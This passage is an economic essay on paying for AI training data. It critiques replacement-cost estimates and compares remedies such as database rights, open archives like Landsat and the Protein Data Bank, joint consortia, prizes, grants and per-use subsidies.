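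Kandpal and Raffel chose replacement cost because they wanted to know what developers owe writers. Replacement cost is a poor guide to price, since no sensible buyer pays more to replace something than it is worth. Their method puts the cost of a 2,000-word blog post at $4. Suppose five laboratories each have a model worth $10 billion, trained on 10 trillion tokens, with a data elasticity of 0.06. One more post of average usefulness would add about 16 cents to the value of each model, or 80 cents in total, so it would not be worth commissioning for training at $4.

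The post still passes the test if its readers, who are users too, together gain more than $3.20. Most web text presumably exists because it was worth writing for readers alone. The 80 cents also leaves out any value the models have beyond the laboratories. If society gained ten times as much from the models as the laboratories do, the post would be worth $8 as training data and would pass without any readers. Nobody knows that multiple, so replacement cost cannot show whether the world has too little text.

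Replacement-cost estimates are far too low for some data. Kandpal and Raffel's method prices a 5,000-word scientific paper at $11, even if the paper's experiments cost millions.

The comparison with company revenue also doesn't account for nonrivalry. For eight of ten developers, replacing the text would cost more than 10% of annual revenue, and for three of them it would cost more than their entire annual revenue. These figures count the full cost of a dataset against each developer, but a web page has to be written only once, however many developers train on it. If ten developers trained on the same $10 billion of text and split the cost equally, each would owe $1 billion.

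### Paying for data and keeping it open

Any price above the cost of copying rewards producers and keeps out some users. Remedies differ in how they handle this conflict:

| Remedy | Effect on making data | Effect on using it |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger rights | Higher income for owners who can find buyers | Shuts out users who cannot pay or cannot reach the owner |
| Public datasets | As much as the budget allows | Free for everyone |
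| Joint commissioning | Pays for what all members want | Open to members, or to everyone if they agree |
| Prizes | Pays for success, but only afterwards | Free if the rules require publication |
| Subsidies | Lowers the producer's cost | Depends on the conditions |

The EU tried stronger rights in 1996, when it gave companies that invest in databases a new right to stop others from extracting the contents. When the European Commission evaluated the right in 2005, a leading industry directory listed 3,095 databases from the EU, almost the same number as in 1998, and the Commission called the effect on production unproven. The number of databases doesn't measure their size or quality, but a strong incentive should have raised it at least somewhat.

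Restricting access to data can substantially reduce the research done with it. The company Celera sequenced many human genes before the publicly funded Human Genome Project reached them, and sold access under contracts that limited what buyers could do with the data. The economist Heidi Williams found 20 to 30% less subsequent research and product development on these genes than on genes the public project had sequenced first. The public project had also sequenced Celera's genes again by 2003, duplicating the expense.

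Payment for each use restricts access less, but rewards only part of what makes an archive useful. In *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026), a consultant who tracks AI in newsrooms calls the market for deals with model makers effectively closed. Pachal writes that several companies are testing payments for content that contributes to an answer, and cites research in which only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieved made it into its answers. A local investigation that nobody asks about this year would earn nothing, even if it is the only source when somebody asks next year.

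Public datasets remove the restriction altogether. The US government used to charge about $600 for a Landsat satellite image, and in its best year it sold around 25,000. It made the archive free in 2008, and users downloaded more than a million images in the first year. The images already existed, so the old price had mainly kept people from using them.

The Protein Data Bank, an open archive of protein structures, depends on funding and on a rule by which journals and funders require scientists to deposit the structures they publish. DeepMind trained its AlphaFold model on about 170,000 of these structures, which would have cost about $17 billion to produce at roughly $100,000 each. No laboratory would have bought them to train a model, but research grants had already paid for them, and the archive made them usable by everyone. DeepMind later released predicted structures for more than 200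 million proteins.

Open text collections have so far done more to help people use existing text than to produce new text. Kandpal and Raffel list three, including the Common Pile, that gather hundreds of billions to trillions of words of public-domain or freely licensed text. In contrast, volunteers for Mozilla's Common Voice record new speech.

Drug companies have shown that competitors can commission data together. In 1999 ten of them and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, formed the SNP Consortium to look for 300,000 common variations in human DNA. Each company paid at least $3 million, and the trust added $14 million. By 2001 the consortium had helped to map more than 1.4 million variations, free for anyone to use. The companies sold medicines, not genetic data, and feared that smaller firms would patent the variations first. AI laboratories sell something much closer to their data,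 which makes an agreement harder.

Giving funders temporary exclusive access can help pay for new data. In 2018 six companies agreed to pay $10 million each to sequence genes from the 500,000 volunteers of UK Biobank, a British health study, in return for six to 12 months of exclusive access before other researchers got the data. This arrangement suits data that loses value slowly, such as gene sequences, better than text about current events.

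Prizes let a sponsor pay for work without knowing in advance who can do it. The Vesuvius Challenge published scans of carbonised Roman scrolls and in 2024 awarded $700,000 to three students who had used machine learning to read several passages. The prize drew people to the glamorous problem of reading the scrolls, but the tedious work of producing data needed wages, so the organisers also hired a team to trace the papyrus layers in the scans and gave the results to every contestant.

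Grants can pay those wages. The US National Institutes of Health set aside $130 million in 2022 for medical datasets designed for AI. By late 2024, one project had released records of 1,067 of a planned 4,000 people, some with diabetes and some without. Under grants, officials choose which datasets to fund, and the funding is the same whether or not anyone uses the data.

A sponsor could avoid this by paying for use, which corrected both losses in Romer's model. Suppose a government promised the maker of the $10 million dataset $2 million for each laboratory that trained on it, and the laboratories paid nothing. If all five used it, the maker would recover its costs and every laboratory would have the data. If only two did, the maker would lose $6 million, so it would have a reason to find out beforehand what the laboratories need. The government would have to check that the use was real,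 because a laboratory could falsely claim to have trained on the data without losing any money.
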